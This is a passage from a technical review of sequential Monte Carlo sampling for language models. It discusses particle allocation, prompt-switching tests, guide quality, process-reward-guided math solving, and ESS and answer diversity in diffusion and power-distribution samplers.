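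An estimate can help to decide where more particles are worthwhile even if its absolute value has not settled. The ranking of problems by a closely related estimate hardly changed between 8 and 64 particles, with correlations of at least 0.95. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by their estimated entropy at n = 8. Averaged over three runs, using 64 particles changed accuracy by −0.6 points in the lowest third, +2.4 in the middle and +2.6 in the highest. Rerunning only the problems with high estimates matched the accuracy of 64 particles while using 34% fewer on average.

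### Tests with a known target

All these diagnostics are indirect because exact samples from the target are normally unavailable. Golowich and colleagues avoided this difficulty with a task they call prompt switching, in which the base model is a language model with one prompt and the target is the same model with another. Exact samples from the target are therefore easy to draw. The final weight of a text is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. The ideal guide is the same ratio for a partial text, so it is also easy to compute.

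One experiment measured SMC's sampling error on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It compared the average log-probability of the token at each position in SMC's outputs with the average in exact target samples, under both the base prompt and the target prompt. The error is the sum of the absolute differences. It is zero if SMC samples the target correctly, but it can also be zero for some incorrect distributions, so it is a weaker test than total variation distance.

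One experiment isolated the effect of a bad guide. The base and target prompts were identical and asked for a short story, for instance about a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom. Ordinary sampling would therefore have been exact, and the ideal guide would have been one for every text. The researchers distorted it with 50 other prompts that asked for the story in a particular style, such as a news article. The guide after t of T tokens was

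V = (probability under the style prompt / probability under the target prompt)^(a(1 − t/T)).

This distortion favours the wrong style early on, then fades until it disappears at the last token. They ran SMC 200 times for each style, with a = 2, 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens. They also estimated the KL divergence between the target's distribution over half-finished texts and the one implied by the guide. Across the 50 styles, this divergence had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error. Three other sets of prompts and a weaker distortion gave similar results.

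The theorem for SMC uses the chi-square divergence, but estimates of it varied too much to be usable, so the experiment did not test the exact formula. It does support the general prediction that worse guides cause larger errors.

Golowich and colleagues then varied the distance between base and target by using the 50 style prompts as targets. They used the exact guide, 32 particles and texts of 32 tokens. Sampling error rose clearly with the KL divergence per token, which they used in place of C_act, the factor in the SMC bound that is practically impossible to compute.

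They also varied the number of particles from 2 to 128, using 50 sets of prompts and distorted guides with a = 1. SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew, and SMC consistently did better than best-of-n and sequential importance sampling, which chooses each token in proportion to p × V without resampling.

The comparison with best-of-n is less informative because best-of-n picks the text with the largest probability ratio. With a large n, it can overshoot the target and pick texts that are unusually typical of the new prompt. Soft best-of-n, which is designed to approximate the target, would have been a fairer comparison.

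### When a worse approximation gives better answers

Golowich and colleagues also tested SMC on mathematics problems, where the goal is a correct answer rather than an accurate sample. They used a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters and a process reward model with seven billion. SMC resampled after blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. Because the reward model was unreliable on text that stopped in the middle of a sentence or formula, they cut each block at its last natural break. At the end, SMC returned the particle with the highest score, so the method combined resampling with best-of-n.

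With 32 particles and 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the large majority of MATH500 problems and on most AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Earlier studies mostly reported averages, which could have hidden many problems on which resampling lowered accuracy.

This comparison used 100 runs of each method, so the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences on single problems may be noise. The methods had the same number of samples but used different amounts of computation. SMC may score a 2,048-token solution 32 times, while best-of-n scores it once, and Golowich and colleagues identify this scoring as the main use of computation.

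The theory predicted accuracy less well. In the test on ten MATH500 problems described earlier, sharpening the process reward model's scores often raised both accuracy and the chi-square divergence from the target, the opposite of what the bounds on sampling error would suggest. The researchers measured accuracy using a randomly chosen final particle, so that choosing the best one would not affect the result.

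Their explanation is that solving a problem requires only one correct answer, while sampling the target requires every kind of correct answer in the right proportion. The table compares the distributions that two guides imply for a hypothetical problem with three correct approaches, each with a third of the target's probability.

| | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C | Wrong | Chi-square divergence |
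|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild guide | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 1 |
| Sharp guide | 97.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 121 |

The sharp guide is almost always right, but its divergence is 121 times as large because it nearly eliminates two of the approaches. Golowich and colleagues conclude that, for this purpose, the theory should address whether a sampler reaches some part of the target distribution, not whether it reproduces all of it. The full distribution still matters when the goal is to estimate an average or preserve variety.

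### Reported ESS and variety

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the ESS of a different kind of text generator, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step it keeps the tokens it is most confident about. The researchers generated four texts in parallel and weighted each by the product of the probabilities of the tokens kept in it, so they needed no separate reward model.

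For LLaDA-1.5, the final ESS was 2.79 out of 4 on GSM8K, 3.52 on the MATH benchmark, and, on two programming tests, 2.65 on HumanEval and 3.05 on MBPP. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the particles did not collapse to a single dominant particle.

The evidence is weak. The sampler checked the ESS after each block of tokens and resampled if it was below 2, so the final ESS reflects only the weights accumulated since the last resampling and does not detect the copies that resampling makes. Four particles are also too few to measure the spread of the weights well. When the log-weights are normal with τ = 1, the ESS is typically about 2.7 for four draws, or two thirds of the maximum, but only 37% of the maximum for a large batch. If one output in ten belongs to some important group, four independent draws miss the group 66% of the time.

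Other results from the same paper are more informative about resampling. In 24% to 31% of blocks, the particle with the highest probability at the end was not the one with the highest probability at the start, so keeping several particles sometimes changed the outcome. With Dream-7B and equal computation, Luo and colleagues' method averaged 57.5% accuracy over the four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for best-of-n and 53.2% for a single output.

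Using more particles also reduced variety. In open-ended writing with a smaller model, increasing n from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 46.8 to 20.5. It also lowered the entropy of the generated text from 5.33 to 5.00, further below the 5.44 of the original human-written data.

Counting different answers measures variety more directly than the ESS does. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues counted them for Power-SMC on MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 particles. For the power distribution, the reward strength λ is α − 1.

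| λ | Average number of distinct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.2 |

Some of this decline is correct, since a stronger target should concentrate on fewer answers. The rest may come from resampling, which leaves the particles with common ancestors. Taking one particle from each of 32 separate runs would help distinguish the two causes, because those particles would share no ancestors.

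In either case, agreement among the particles becomes a poor sign that an answer is right. The researchers measured how often a correctly answered problem had more agreement than an incorrectly answered one. The rate fell from 83% at λ = 0.5 to 60% at λ = 7; chance would be 50%.
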